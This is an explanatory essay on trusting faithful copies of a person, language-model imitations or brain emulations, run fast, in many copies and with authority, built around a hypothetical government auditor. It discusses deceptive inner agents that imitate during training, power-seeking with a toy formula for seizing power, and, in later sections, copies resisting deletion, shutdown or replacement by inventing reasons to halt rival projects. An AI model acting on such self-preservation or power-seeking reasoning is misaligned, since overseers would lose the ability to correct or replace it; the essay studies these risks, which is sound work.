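# Trusting a Faithful Copy of a Human with Superhuman Speed, Numbers and Power

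## Human imitations, and what speed, copying and power add

A human imitation is a system built only to do what a particular person would do in the same situation. Safety researchers worry most about a different kind of AI, one that pursues a goal or a reward and may reach it in ways its designers never wanted. Some proposals for safe AI would therefore copy the behaviour of people with good judgement and give the copies the work that would otherwise go to a goal-seeking machine.

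Much of the debate about these proposals concerns accuracy, since a poor imitation may not behave like any real person. Even a perfect imitation raises another worry. Thousands of copies might run on computers at once, think thousands of times faster than a person, and hold authority that no one has held before, and nobody has ever earned trust under those conditions.

An imitation of a person is *faithful* if nobody can tell its behaviour apart from the person's, faults included. A faithful imitation of a liar therefore lies about as often and as well as the liar does. The *original* is the person the builders copied, a *copy* is one running instance of the imitation, and a *lineage* is all the copies descended from one original.

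### Two routes

The first route is imitation learning, an old and common technique that trains a model to predict and reproduce recorded human behaviour. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though few engineers describe the work that way. To imitate a specific person, developers usually give a general language model that person's messages, interviews or survey answers, either in the prompt or through further training.

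The second route is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would. Researchers would preserve the brain, image it finely enough to see individual synapses, trace the connections and then run a model of every neuron.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a diary to show how much training a model on a person's writing differs from emulating their brain. A language model trained on someone's diary can write in that person's style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The same difference applies to any judgement the person never had occasion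 to write down.

Philosophers have mostly asked questions about uploading other than whether to trust the copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious (he thinks a good enough one would) and whether it would be the same person (he is unsure). We can decide whether to trust a copy without answering either question, because a copy with authority does the same good or harm either way. But his distinction between destructive and non-destructive uploading matters in practice. If the scan destroys the brain, as the first scans probably would, nobody can later ask the original whether the copy is behaving as they would have.

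### How good the language-model versions are

People already use human imitations. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and let it talk to the company's more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose 2026 version uses a recent frontier model, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and had the model predict answers it had not seen. On a standard survey of social attitudes, its predictions matched participants' own answers 72.8% of the time. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their first answers 79.5% of the time.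 Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the model covered about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

That is impressive, but the two-hour interviews and the surveys did not help the model predict how the same participants played games for real money. In these games, participants split a sum with a stranger, decided whether to trust someone with money, and contributed to a common pot. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.21 when the participants repeated the games themselves. These were the only tasks in the study where a person could gain at someone else's expense.

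*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models across 164 outcomes. Those with rich personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, barely above the 0.746 for those with demographics only. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did better with German panel data, reaching 78.8% at best, but their measure gives credit for near misses, so answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person said 5 earns 0.833. A model can do well on such a measure by guessing what people in general would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models with low average error gave answers very close to the population's typical ones.

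Convincing a person's acquaintances is harder than matching that person's questionnaire answers. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers found a model's replies at least as plausibly human as the real person's, while seven people who knew the person preferred the real replies. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built an imitation of one author from ten years of private messages and had friends chat with both for up to ten minutes. The friends picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to rule out chance. Their complaints included too many emojis and a failure to object when one friend called the imitation incompetent, where the author "would've pushed back". Letting such a remark pass is a small flaw in a companion but would be a serious one in an inspector. The prompt told the imitation to stay on topic, which may explain its response, and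 the underlying model was already old.

None of these tests ran longer than a questionnaire or a short chat, and none gave the imitation authority over anyone.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. A fruit fly's brain has around 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human's. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

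In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a software model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model cannot form a memory (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). After the release of a new map of the male fly's nervous system, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly playing Beat Saber had learned a single track and could not play others.

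Memory is the harder part of emulating a brain for long-term use. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To function for a working week, it needs the rules by which synapses change, and neuroscientists do not know these well enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked with an AI model on the estimates, compares the effects of slightly wrong rules to those of long-term drug use, with the copy still recognisable but its learning, emotions and personality altered.

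One of the human-scale brain simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues review ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so a year of computing would simulate three to six days. It had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on about 14,000 graphics chips. Its builders inferred the connections from brain scans, so it does not copy any person's actual wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a detailed emulation would need roughly 20,000 high-end AI chips. It would run at no more than about five times human speed, because the chips must synchronise after every tiny step of simulated time. These figures are rough, and better algorithms could change them.

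The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Much more capable AI could shorten that considerably, though the memo's author still expects at least about a year of physical work after such AI arrives, because tissue takes time to prepare and someone has to try the method on mice first. As of late 2026, language models are fast and can run in large numbers, but they don't reproduce a particular person very faithfully. Emulation could, but it doesn't exist yet, and the first emulations would probably be few and slow.

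### The appeal and the difficulty

The main reason to copy a person is that people know a good deal about judging people. A government can read thirty years of an official's decisions and talk to colleagues who disliked the official, but a new AI system has no such history. The official also has a sense of what an instruction means. A decent administrator asked to cut a hospital's costs knows, without being told, not to turn off the heating in winter. The simplest version of the plan is to record a group of well-meaning people at work, train a model until it behaves as they do, freeze it, and run as many copies as the job needs. Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that the training method itself is unlikely to produce a system that threatens humanity.

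A faithful copy reproduces all of a person's traits, including those that make the person less trustworthy. An honest auditor may still want promotion, resent a rival, or shade the truth to protect a colleague, and knows from a career of audits how people hide things. More accurate copying will not remove these traits, because they are part of the person being copied. The builders could try to edit out the ambition and the capacity to deceive, but then they would have made a different person, and the original's thirty years of good conduct would no longer be evidence that the result can be trusted.

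Those thirty years cover only the situations the original person met. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as a copy's. It suggests that a purpose-built AI might deserve more confidence, because developers can inspect and test it far more thoroughly.

### Speed, numbers and power

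Discussions of copied minds tend to run three changes together, and they are worth pulling apart.

Speed changes how much a copy lives through. *Subjective time* is time as the copy lives it, and it equals calendar time multiplied by speed. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day holds 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. At 100 times, one calendar year holds 100 subjective years. (Whether a language model lives through anything is an open question. For such a system, subjective time measures how much thinking and acting it gets through, in terms of how long the original would have needed.)

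Numbers change how much work gets done, and how often the same habit of mind turns up. Total work in person-years is the number of copies, times their speed, times the calendar years they run. Very different arrangements can give the same total:

| One calendar year of running | Subjective years per copy | Person-years in all |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 copy at human speed | 1 | 1 |
| 1 copy at 100 times human speed | 100 | 100 |
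| 100,000 copies at human speed | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 100 | 100,000 |

In the third row, no copy ages by more than a year, but all 100,000 copies share one person's blind spots. The fourth row has far fewer copies, and each has had a century to change its mind about what matters, which is the problem of value drift.

Power is control over what happens to other people, including control over things they need. It requires neither speed nor numbers. A single copy running at human speed has power if it can cut off a city's electricity, while a million fast copies that only mark practice exams have very little. But speed can turn modest authority into considerable power by making it harder for people to keep the copy in check. If a copy runs at 100 times human speed and meets a minister every Monday, it has nearly two years to think between meetings.

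### The auditor

Suppose a government wants to supervise every AI project in the country but cannot find enough qualified people. It proposes to copy one respected auditor, aged 55. It would run 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed for one calendar year, giving them authority to halt any project.

Each copy would live 100 subjective years, and together the copies would work 100,000 person-years, about as much as 2,500 human auditors do in forty-year careers. If the copies ran without interruption, each would have lived 155 years by the end of the year, nearly two-thirds of them after the copying. "Any project" would include projects to build the copies' replacements.

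Nobody could carry this out in 2026. By the memo's estimates, running 1,000 emulations at human speed would take 20 million high-end chips, half the world stock it projects for the end of the year, and 100 times human speed could not be reached on that hardware at any price. A thousand language models are easy to run, but none is a faithful copy of an auditor. The case therefore assumes the technology exists, so that we can consider how the government should use it.

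The government, or whoever advises it, would have to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Does the copy have goals, or does it only reproduce what the auditor would do?
2. If the auditor is ambitious, would the copies seek power for themselves?
3. How much do experiments on people given power reveal about a copy with far more of it?
4. What does the conduct of rulers and officials with concentrated power add?
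5. Is this auditor the right person to copy, and what should count against a candidate?
6. Which tests must a copy pass before it receives any authority?
7. How fast should it run, and for how long before someone ends the run and starts afresh from an earlier saved state?
8. If copies can be made freely, which personalities will come to outnumber the others?
9. How many posts may one lineage hold?
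10. What limits should bind the copies' lifetime, numbers and authority, and who could enforce them against minds that think 100 times faster?
11. Should the government run the copies at all, and on what terms?

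## Does copying a person produce an agent with goals?

An agent is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. A chess program that searches for a winning line is goal-directed. People are too, to some extent. They plan careers and save for houses, but they also act from habit, settle for good enough and lose interest. One practical sign that an agent has a goal is that it looks for another route when somebody blocks the first.

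A copy of the auditor might have goals, even though imitation learning rewards a system only for matching what the person did, never for getting results. The auditor wants things, and much of what an auditor does makes sense only as a means to an end. For example, asking for the same invoice three times seems odd unless you know that the auditor suspects fraud.

### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that this could make imitation dangerous. A flexible model trained to predict someone's decisions will tend to learn a compact way to do so. Because the person made those decisions by planning, a good imitator should learn something close to their planning process. But it is unlikely to learn that process exactly, and a slightly flawed version may lack the limits that kept the person's planning harmless. Such a planner could have reasons to gather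 resources or avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

Krueger gives the example of an AI that learns how a person plans but not the limit on how far ahead the person looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor ignores any consequences more than two years away. Requesting a missing document takes 0.1 units of effort and brings 1 unit of benefit within the week, so the auditor requests it. Building a private network of informants takes 5 units of effort and brings 1 unit of benefit a year. Over two years that is a net loss of 3, so the auditor doesn't build one. A planner that counts fifty years gets a net gain of 45, and for a planner with no time limit the gain is unbounded.

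All of these planners would request the document. If the training record holds only decisions like that one, it fits the auditor and the planner with no horizon equally well, and "count all the consequences" is a shorter rule than "count the consequences for two years". Krueger mentions the same problem for people who can have enough of something, since the model may learn that they want it but not the point at which they stop.

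The gap is visible in the mathematics of behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. In the notation of *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h,g)\right]$$

Here *h* is what the system has observed so far, *g* is the task, *a* is what the person did, and π is the probability the model gave to that action. The average covers only 𝒟, the recorded demonstrations. Two models that give the same probabilities to the recorded actions therefore get the same score, even if they would behave very differently in unrecorded situations.

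Krueger was unsure how much this matters and listed several reasons it might not. Small mistakes in the imitation could be harmless. If the person relies on context the model doesn't have, the model may learn something quite unlike the person's planning. Developers could also choose a type of model that cannot easily represent planning, though it would be little use to the government, since running an audit requires planning.

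The argument mostly wouldn't apply to a whole brain emulation, which would copy the person's planning directly, including its limits. But some limits come from a person's circumstances. A 55-year-old auditor may plan only ten years ahead because retirement is ten years away. Each copy in the government's plan has 100 subjective years of work ahead of it, and might start planning that far ahead, just as the auditor would if told the same thing. The limit would then disappear even if the copying were accurate.

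### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitation that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, and anyone could tell it from a person. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, so they want very careful arguments from anybody who thinks it would end up behaving so unlike one.

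When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on a forum in 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. Barnett pointed out that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so we have "zero data" on what a person with that ability would do. Grilo replied with a guess that people don't much want such power, and that someone given $10 million would sooner invest it than gamble for $10 trillion. Barnett, also guessing, would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

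Barnett's objection does serious damage to the observation about control, especially here, where the government means to hand the copies their power. Barnett's own reason for thinking imitations safe is that they will probably be weak, which is no comfort once someone has given them authority to halt any project in the country. The observation about extinction survives better. Almost everybody opposes human extinction, whether or not they could bring it about, and a faithful copy of almost anybody would oppose it too. (Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death. That is a reason to take care over whom to copy.)

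### Their reply to Krueger

Cohen and Hutter answer a more extreme version of Krueger's argument. In this version, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might model the person as acting optimally and therefore act optimally itself. For nearly any X, the optimal plan would begin by taking control of everything that could interfere. It is fair to answer this version because Krueger had explained in an earlier forum discussion that the worry was superhuman planning, which may be simpler to describe than human planning.

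They answer that no one in the data behaves like that. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but has not seized the world's resources to get the wording right. A model that predicted such behaviour would be inaccurate from the start, and training would discard it. They also consider a model that plans like a human in most situations and optimally in a few, where the person's recorded choices happened to be perfect. They think an imitator would be unlikely to learn such a cumbersome description of its data. If the learned explanation is only slightly wrong, they expect training to make the small change that fits the data better.

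This argument is convincing against an optimal planner, but less so against a planner that reasons at the auditor's level and differs only in lacking the two-year limit. Training corrects a small error only if the recorded decisions expose it. The record contains evidence of the limit only if the auditor had many chances to cultivate informants and passed them up. For anyone training a copy, the opportunities a person declined are therefore at least as useful as the work they did, but ordinary records rarely include them.

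Krueger called the point about discarded models a very good argument but did not decide whether it was conclusive. The remaining worry was that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the particular person's shortcuts and restrictions, and would be dangerous in the interval. But a half-trained model can do damage only if someone lets it act, so developers could avoid this by finishing the training first.

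Situations missing from the demonstrations are a familiar problem in robotics. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) explains that behavioural cloning teaches a robot only what the expert did in the states the expert visited. After one mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and it often hasn't learned how to recover. One remedy in *Physical AI* is to have the expert supervise the system in the situations it reaches. The auditor could do that for a copy running at human speed, but a copy running at 100 times human speed would wait 100 subjective days for an answer that arrived the next day.

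### Do models of people lose human limits?

There is some evidence that copying a person produces an agent with goals, though none of it comes from a pure imitator. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested expected people to make more rational decisions than they do. The tests used older models.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models simulated real customers using a shopping assistant. They took about as many turns as the customers and finished their tasks about as reliably. But the models explored more widely, clicking on more recommendations and writing longer queries, while the customers quickly narrowed their search to what mattered to them. The two groups chose exactly the same product only 2% of the time. A more thorough search is harmless in a shop, but in an audit it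 might turn up options that the auditor would never have thought of, including some that the auditor had never had to reject in order to behave well.

Some of the human limits that a copy lacks may be limits on good behavior. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), language models are more strategic than people in "beauty contest" games, where each player tries to guess a fraction of the average guess. Their guesses are closer to those of perfectly rational players. The paper also reports that models share money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and that these differences persist across model generations. A copy of the auditor made this way might be more strategic, fairer and more cooperative than the auditor, and all of these differences would be errors for the government's purposes.

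Developers had trained these models to do more than imitate. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners, or systems trained to earn a reward. Developers start from a model that only predicts text and penalise the trained system for behaving too differently from it. Cohen and colleagues show that when the starting model predicts a trusted person, this penalty does not reliably control a sufficiently advanced system. So the safety case for pure imitation doesn't apply to a commercial chatbot told to behave like the auditor, which is how someone would most likely build the copy today.

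### A planner inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a different argument on Twitter in 2023. He said that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain, somewhere, the ability to reason from ends to means. Cohen and Hutter describe how this would become dangerous. The part of the system that does the reasoning would infer that control over humans would serve its ends, and so would take control.

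They reply that the system needs only the human sort of reasoning, which is decent but a bit lazy, not the sort that considers every resource in the universe. They also point out that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and some account of what those actions do. If asked how to get computers manufactured using only a keyboard, it returns keystrokes that would send certain emails and make certain payments, but no computers get made unless something types those keystrokes. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the routine exists, but not that anything in the system would carry out its plans.

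That is a good reply to the fear of a hidden planner with its own goals. It doesn't protect against the auditor's goals, because the government's scheme carries out whatever the copies decide. If the real auditor would work out that halting one project puts pressure on another, and would then sign the order, a faithful copy signs it and the project stops. The copy also might not share the auditor's laziness, which comes partly from a lack of time. With nearly two years between meetings, it could check every step of a plan that the auditor would have sketched on the train.

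Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, also gives a reason to doubt that an imitator needs only human-level ability. The internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A person can write such a list by multiplying, but a predictor has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow it. Similarly, an actress who plays you perfectly has to know which errors you will make, but knowing them doesn't make her as error-prone as you are.

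Commenters replied that this describes the training task but doesn't settle how the trained system thinks. One added that predicting people well enough to pass for a typical human is much easier than predicting them almost perfectly. But the government wants a faithful copy, and a model that faithful may have abilities the auditor lacks.

Something in the model would have to use those abilities for its own purposes, and Cohen and Hutter discuss two ways this might happen. In one, the part of the model that decides where to direct attention has the goal of predicting accurately, and seeks control of the outside world to predict better. They answer that this part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest explanation that fits what it has observed is that its world ends when that computation ends.

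In the other, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about reinforcement learning, a hidden agent imitates the human throughout training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such an agent would only approve whatever another part of the network predicts the human would do, so a component that always outputs "yes" would work equally well. Each round of training would therefore tend to gradually remove the agent or put its parameters to better use.

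They don't consider this argument conclusive, and they admit that networks which reuse the same parameters for several jobs complicate it. The reasoning is plausible, but it concerns systems nobody has built. An emulation avoids the issue because it doesn't predict the auditor from outside, so it needs no separate predictor that could have its own goals.

### The goal now or the goal then

Even if the copy has no goals except the auditor's, it isn't obvious which of those it has. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) and the post before it explored whether AI could be useful without pursuing goals. Shah's example was a system that learns by imitation. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected in the comments that if the person pursues goals, the imitator can predict what they would do in a new situation only by doing the same sort of reasoning. An imitator that can't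 handle new situations is closer to a tool.

Shah accepted that an imitation of a human would be roughly as goal-directed as humans are, but thought it mattered where the goal came from. If an assistant is helping Shah pursue one goal and Shah switches to another, the assistant switches too, because it was pursuing whatever Shah wanted rather than the first goal itself.

The commenter ESRogs asked what would make the assistant switch goals. A system that keeps learning from Shah would switch when Shah did, but a network whose training ended while Shah pursued the first goal would keep pursuing it unless it had also learned how Shah changes goals. Shah agreed, and had been thinking of a system that keeps learning.

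Shah still expected such a system to be less goal-directed than the person, because it would be uncertain about what the person wants and so would have less reason to resist correction. It would acquire things it had seen the person acquire, but might wait and gather evidence when it met something new. The imitation learning of the time had no such caution built in, and Shah thought a system trained that way might acquire the new thing, ignore it or burn it. The difference in goal-directedness shrinks as the copying improves, because a perfect imitation has no uncertainty about what the person would do. Shah allowed that a perfect imitation might be as goal-directed as the person.

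The government plans to copy the auditor once, so every copy would start with the goals the auditor had that day. The copies would also change their minds in the same ways the auditor does, but in response to different experiences. Suppose the copying takes place on 1 January, and by 1 March the auditor has met the patients waiting for a delayed medical AI and come to care more about the harm that halting projects can do. By then each copy has lived about 16 subjective years without meeting those patients. It may have changed its mind about many things, but it has no particular reason to have moved in the same direction as the auditor. Its goals would be ones the auditor might have come to hold after living those 16 years.

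Continued training could keep the copies closer to the living auditor. It would also put the auditor in charge of 1,000 powerful subordinates whose goals follow the auditor's own. The auditor could correct a mistake in all of them at once, but anyone who bribed, threatened or misled the auditor could influence all of them too. If the copies stop learning from the auditor, such pressure can't reach them, but the auditor also can't change them after coming to regret the arrangement.

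### What the safety case covers

Cohen and Hutter make a fairly strong case that pure imitation is unlikely to cause extinction. They recommend that regulators treat imitation learners more leniently than long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible.

Cohen and Hutter do not examine what happens when an imitation runs at 100 times human speed or in 1,000 copies, or abuses of power that leave humanity alive. An official who wants to run copies of the auditor could easily read too much into their work. A copy could halt a rival's project out of spite, shield a former colleague from inspection or demand favours from the companies it oversees. Human officials have done all of these things, so doing them would not make the copy a poor imitation of a person, and nobody could catch it by checking whether it still behaved like one.

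Their argument also depends on the copy behaving as a human would, but there is no human behaviour to compare with that of a copy that works through a subjective century. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the research organisation LawZero names AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities as a possible danger. Even a perfect copy of a person comes close to that description if it runs fast and has broad authority.

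Krueger, Yudkowsky, and Cohen and Hutter mostly disagree about ways an imitation might fail to match the person. Even if more data and better training settled the dispute entirely in Cohen and Hutter's favour, the copies would still pursue goals, because the auditor they imitate does. Whether those goals include power for its own sake depends on the auditor.

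## Would an ambitious person's copy seek power for itself?

Suppose the auditor is ambitious, as people at the top of a profession often are, but in thirty years has never tried to take more power than the job offered. There are at least five possible reasons. The auditor may never have had the chance, may have feared prison and disgrace, or may have thought that taking power was wrong. The colleagues, clerks and police officers whose help the auditor needed might have refused. Or the auditor may have been content with a good salary, a garden and the respect of other auditors.

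A copy would not keep all of these restraints:

| Restraint | What becomes of it in the copy |
|---|---|
| Lack of opportunity | Disappears on the first day, when the copy receives authority to halt any project |
| Fear of punishment | Weakens, because the copy has no career or pension to lose and its run ends within the year |
| Conscience | Survives if the copy is faithful, at least to begin with |
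| Dependence on others | Weakens, because other copies can do much of what colleagues did |
| Contentment with less | Uncertain, because the copy has the auditor's tastes but not the garden |

A faithful copy would still fear disgracing the auditor's name or hurting the auditor's children. But fines and prison, the main punishments courts use, would do little to deter software that owns nothing and will soon stop running.

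### Good behaviour without a chance to misbehave

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on opportunity. Suppose a person tries to seize power if

$$pG-(1-p)L-c>0$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from succeeding, *L* the loss from failing and *c* the pull of conscience. Take *G* = 100, *L* = 10 and *c* = 5, all invented. An official with one chance in a thousand gets 0.1 − 9.99 − 5, or about −15, and stays at the desk. With one chance in five, the same official gets 20 − 8 − 5 = +7 and acts. The official's values are the same in both cases.

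Rearranging the formula gives the chance of success at which this official starts to act, (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*), or about 14%. Below that, the official refuses. But at one chance in a thousand, someone with no conscience also refuses, and so does someone whose conscience is worth 90, so a government would see equally clean records for all three. At one chance in five, anyone with a conscience worth less than 12 would act. If success were certain, only someone with a conscience worth at least 100 would refuse.

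So we can't infer much about the auditor's motives from their past restraint, unless they passed up real chances. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, compares the danger from a power-seeking AI to that of a human coup, which is also hard to observe in advance.

The formula is crude, because most people don't assign their conscience a number and subtract it. Many never think of seizing power at all. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes a separate condition that a planner must consider takeover as an option. The planner must also care about results far enough ahead for the plan to have time to work. A copy of an overworked auditor probably has time to meet both conditions, even if the auditor meets neither.

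Carlsmith also points out, more reassuringly, that classic arguments about AI takeover mostly assume the AI could succeed very easily and in many ways. If success is doubtful, the details of its motives matter much more, including how much it dislikes failing and how strongly it objects to particular steps such as lying. This fits ordinary life, where most of us live among stronger people who don't share our aims but leave us alone, partly because laws make theft risky and trade profitable. A single copy at human speed with no special authority would face much the same incentives, but the government's plan changes them.

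### The sincere reformer

The calculation treats the gain from power as fixed. Yudkowsky has offered an evolutionary explanation of why that gain might rise once a person holds power.

Ancestors who used power to take more mates and give their own children more meat left more descendants. But nobody becomes chief by announcing that they plan to do this, and people are imperfect liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the current rulers are corrupt and that the tribe needs new ones. The young reformer has no plan to abuse power, not even a secret one. After winning, though, the reformer enjoys having power. Some reward seems only fair, the reformer's own children seem more deserving than other people's, and staying in charge still seems best for the tribe.

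If this is right, an auditor asked "Would you abuse this authority?" would honestly say no, but the answer would be nearly useless. A brain emulation would include the auditor's dormant taste for power, but in a language model trained on the auditor's papers, that taste would have to be inferred from other people, including many tyrants.

Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation of power. After a journalist wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote his own account and realised that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone correcting him. The thought gave him a surge of pleasure that he needed a few minutes to fight down. He also cites George Washington, who refused a crown. But he warns against concluding that someone who has resisted temptation is fit to rule. He thinks that person should look for arrangements in which nobody holds unchecked power.

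He concedes that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian, so it is unclear how many chiefs there were for selection to act on. One reader objected that Hitler and Stalin had nearly total power and used it to gain more and to hurt their enemies, with little of the self-indulgence the theory predicts. Another thought the pleasure of power could come from a general urge to test limits, which crows also have, rather than from a special taste for power. A third argued that the explanation needs hardly any psychology, because moral rules settle conflicts between people of roughly equal strength, and anyone strong enough to push others aside has less use for them. Another reader was surprised by the claim that power over others feels sweet and asked for a vote.

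I find the objection about equal strength the most worrying for the government, because it would apply to a copy of almost anybody, whether or not that person wanted power.

Other readers doubted that power changes people much. They suggested that ruthless people may just be better at getting it, or that rulers may do what they would always have approved of. One reader asked whether Stalin, before he had any power, would have objected to sending opponents to labour camps for the sake of Communism. Yudkowsky thought that power both corrupts people and selects for corrupt ones.

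The government needs to know which explanation matters most. If ruthless people are the ones who seek power, it can copy somebody who never sought any. If the problem is bad ideals, carefully questioning the auditor about their ideals might reveal it beforehand. Neither precaution works against a taste for power that most people have without knowing it. Experiments that give power to people who did not seek it can help separate these explanations.

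### Conscience when nobody is watching

Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes an unattributed, pessimistic comment that human friendliness is largely instrumental. On this view, people are friendly because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and their friendliness often breaks down when they gain much more power than others. If so, a faithful copy's friendliness would break down in the same way, even if nobody tampered with the copy and it never improved itself.

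The way people treat animals supports the pessimist. Animals can't bargain or retaliate, and most people eat them. But most people also look after babies and frail parents, and few who became rich and powerful would want to get rid of a distant cousin. Some kindness to the weak is clearly genuine, but it doesn't extend to everyone, and it might not extend to the copy's subjects.

Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses the same problem through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. Byrnes studies how to give a future brain-like AI good motives, and believes that much human decency comes from an innate pleasure in other people's approval. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. That deters lying only while getting caught seems at least slightly possible, and a sufficiently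 powerful mind could find lies that nobody would detect.

The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught lying even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident. So his motive seems to be pride in being honest more than fear of how people will react. People can even try to live up to how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them. The pessimist thinks such pride needs to be reinforced by real approval and a real risk of exposure, and notes that people start behaving badly or strangely when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble.

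Byrnes thinks that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of mind and setting. In the invented numbers above, suppose that 3 of the official's 5 units of conscience are fear of exposure and 2 are pride. With a 12% chance of success, the official gets −1.8 and refuses. Without the fear of exposure, and with everything else unchanged, the official gets +1.2 and no longer refuses.

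If the pessimist is right about topping up, the auditor's copies would be in a bad position. They would experience about two years between weekly meetings with a minister. They could talk to each other in between, but the approval of 999 others with the same faults is a poor check on any of them.

### Interests the auditor never had

A copy may also want things that the auditor never had to think about. Nobody owns the auditor or has set a date for the auditor's death, and the auditor can resign, keep a private diary and refuse a brain operation. But whoever controls a copy's hardware can pause it, edit it, read its memory or run it for another century without asking. Even a copy of someone who had never wanted power over anyone might badly want control of that hardware.

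Even an unselfish copy could want to stay switched on. A copy devoted to public safety, for example, can't stop a dangerous project next month if it is shut down tonight.

Suppose the auditor is so contented that power would be worth only 5. With *L* and *c* as before and one chance in five of success, the result is −12. Even certain success would bring the total only to zero, so this auditor never acts. Now suppose continuing to exist is worth another 70 to the copy. At the same odds the result is +2, and the copy acts. It has the auditor's conscience and modest tastes, but it faces deletion if it doesn't act, whereas the auditor faced only retirement.

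The numbers are invented, and some people would care much less about deletion. Many already accept death for a cause or for their families. Someone who thinks of the other copies as themselves may not mind when one of them stops, but might still fight hard to save the lineage. The builders should find out how the auditor feels about death and deletion before the copying, since a copy of someone terrified of death would have a stronger motive to resist being deleted.

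A copy with these interests could start seeking power without planning to rule anyone. Carlsmith notes that a takeover might start with an AI seeking somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. The government's scheme makes such a start easy, because it lets the copies halt any AI project, including one to build their replacements. Every such project has real faults, so a copy could find some, sincerely believe that they justify a halt, and stay in office another year. Yudkowsky's reformer would do much the same. If the minister announced on Friday that the copies would stop on Monday, each would have about 300 subjective days to think of a reason to continue.

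A copy might also have good reasons to resist control. If it is conscious, owning it looks a lot like slavery, and plenty of decent people would help it escape. The government would then be relying on the copy's conscience, which might lead it to resist. The government can reduce the conflict by offering something better than deletion, such as storage or retirement at low speed, though the copy would have to believe the promise.

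### Human motives as the safe default

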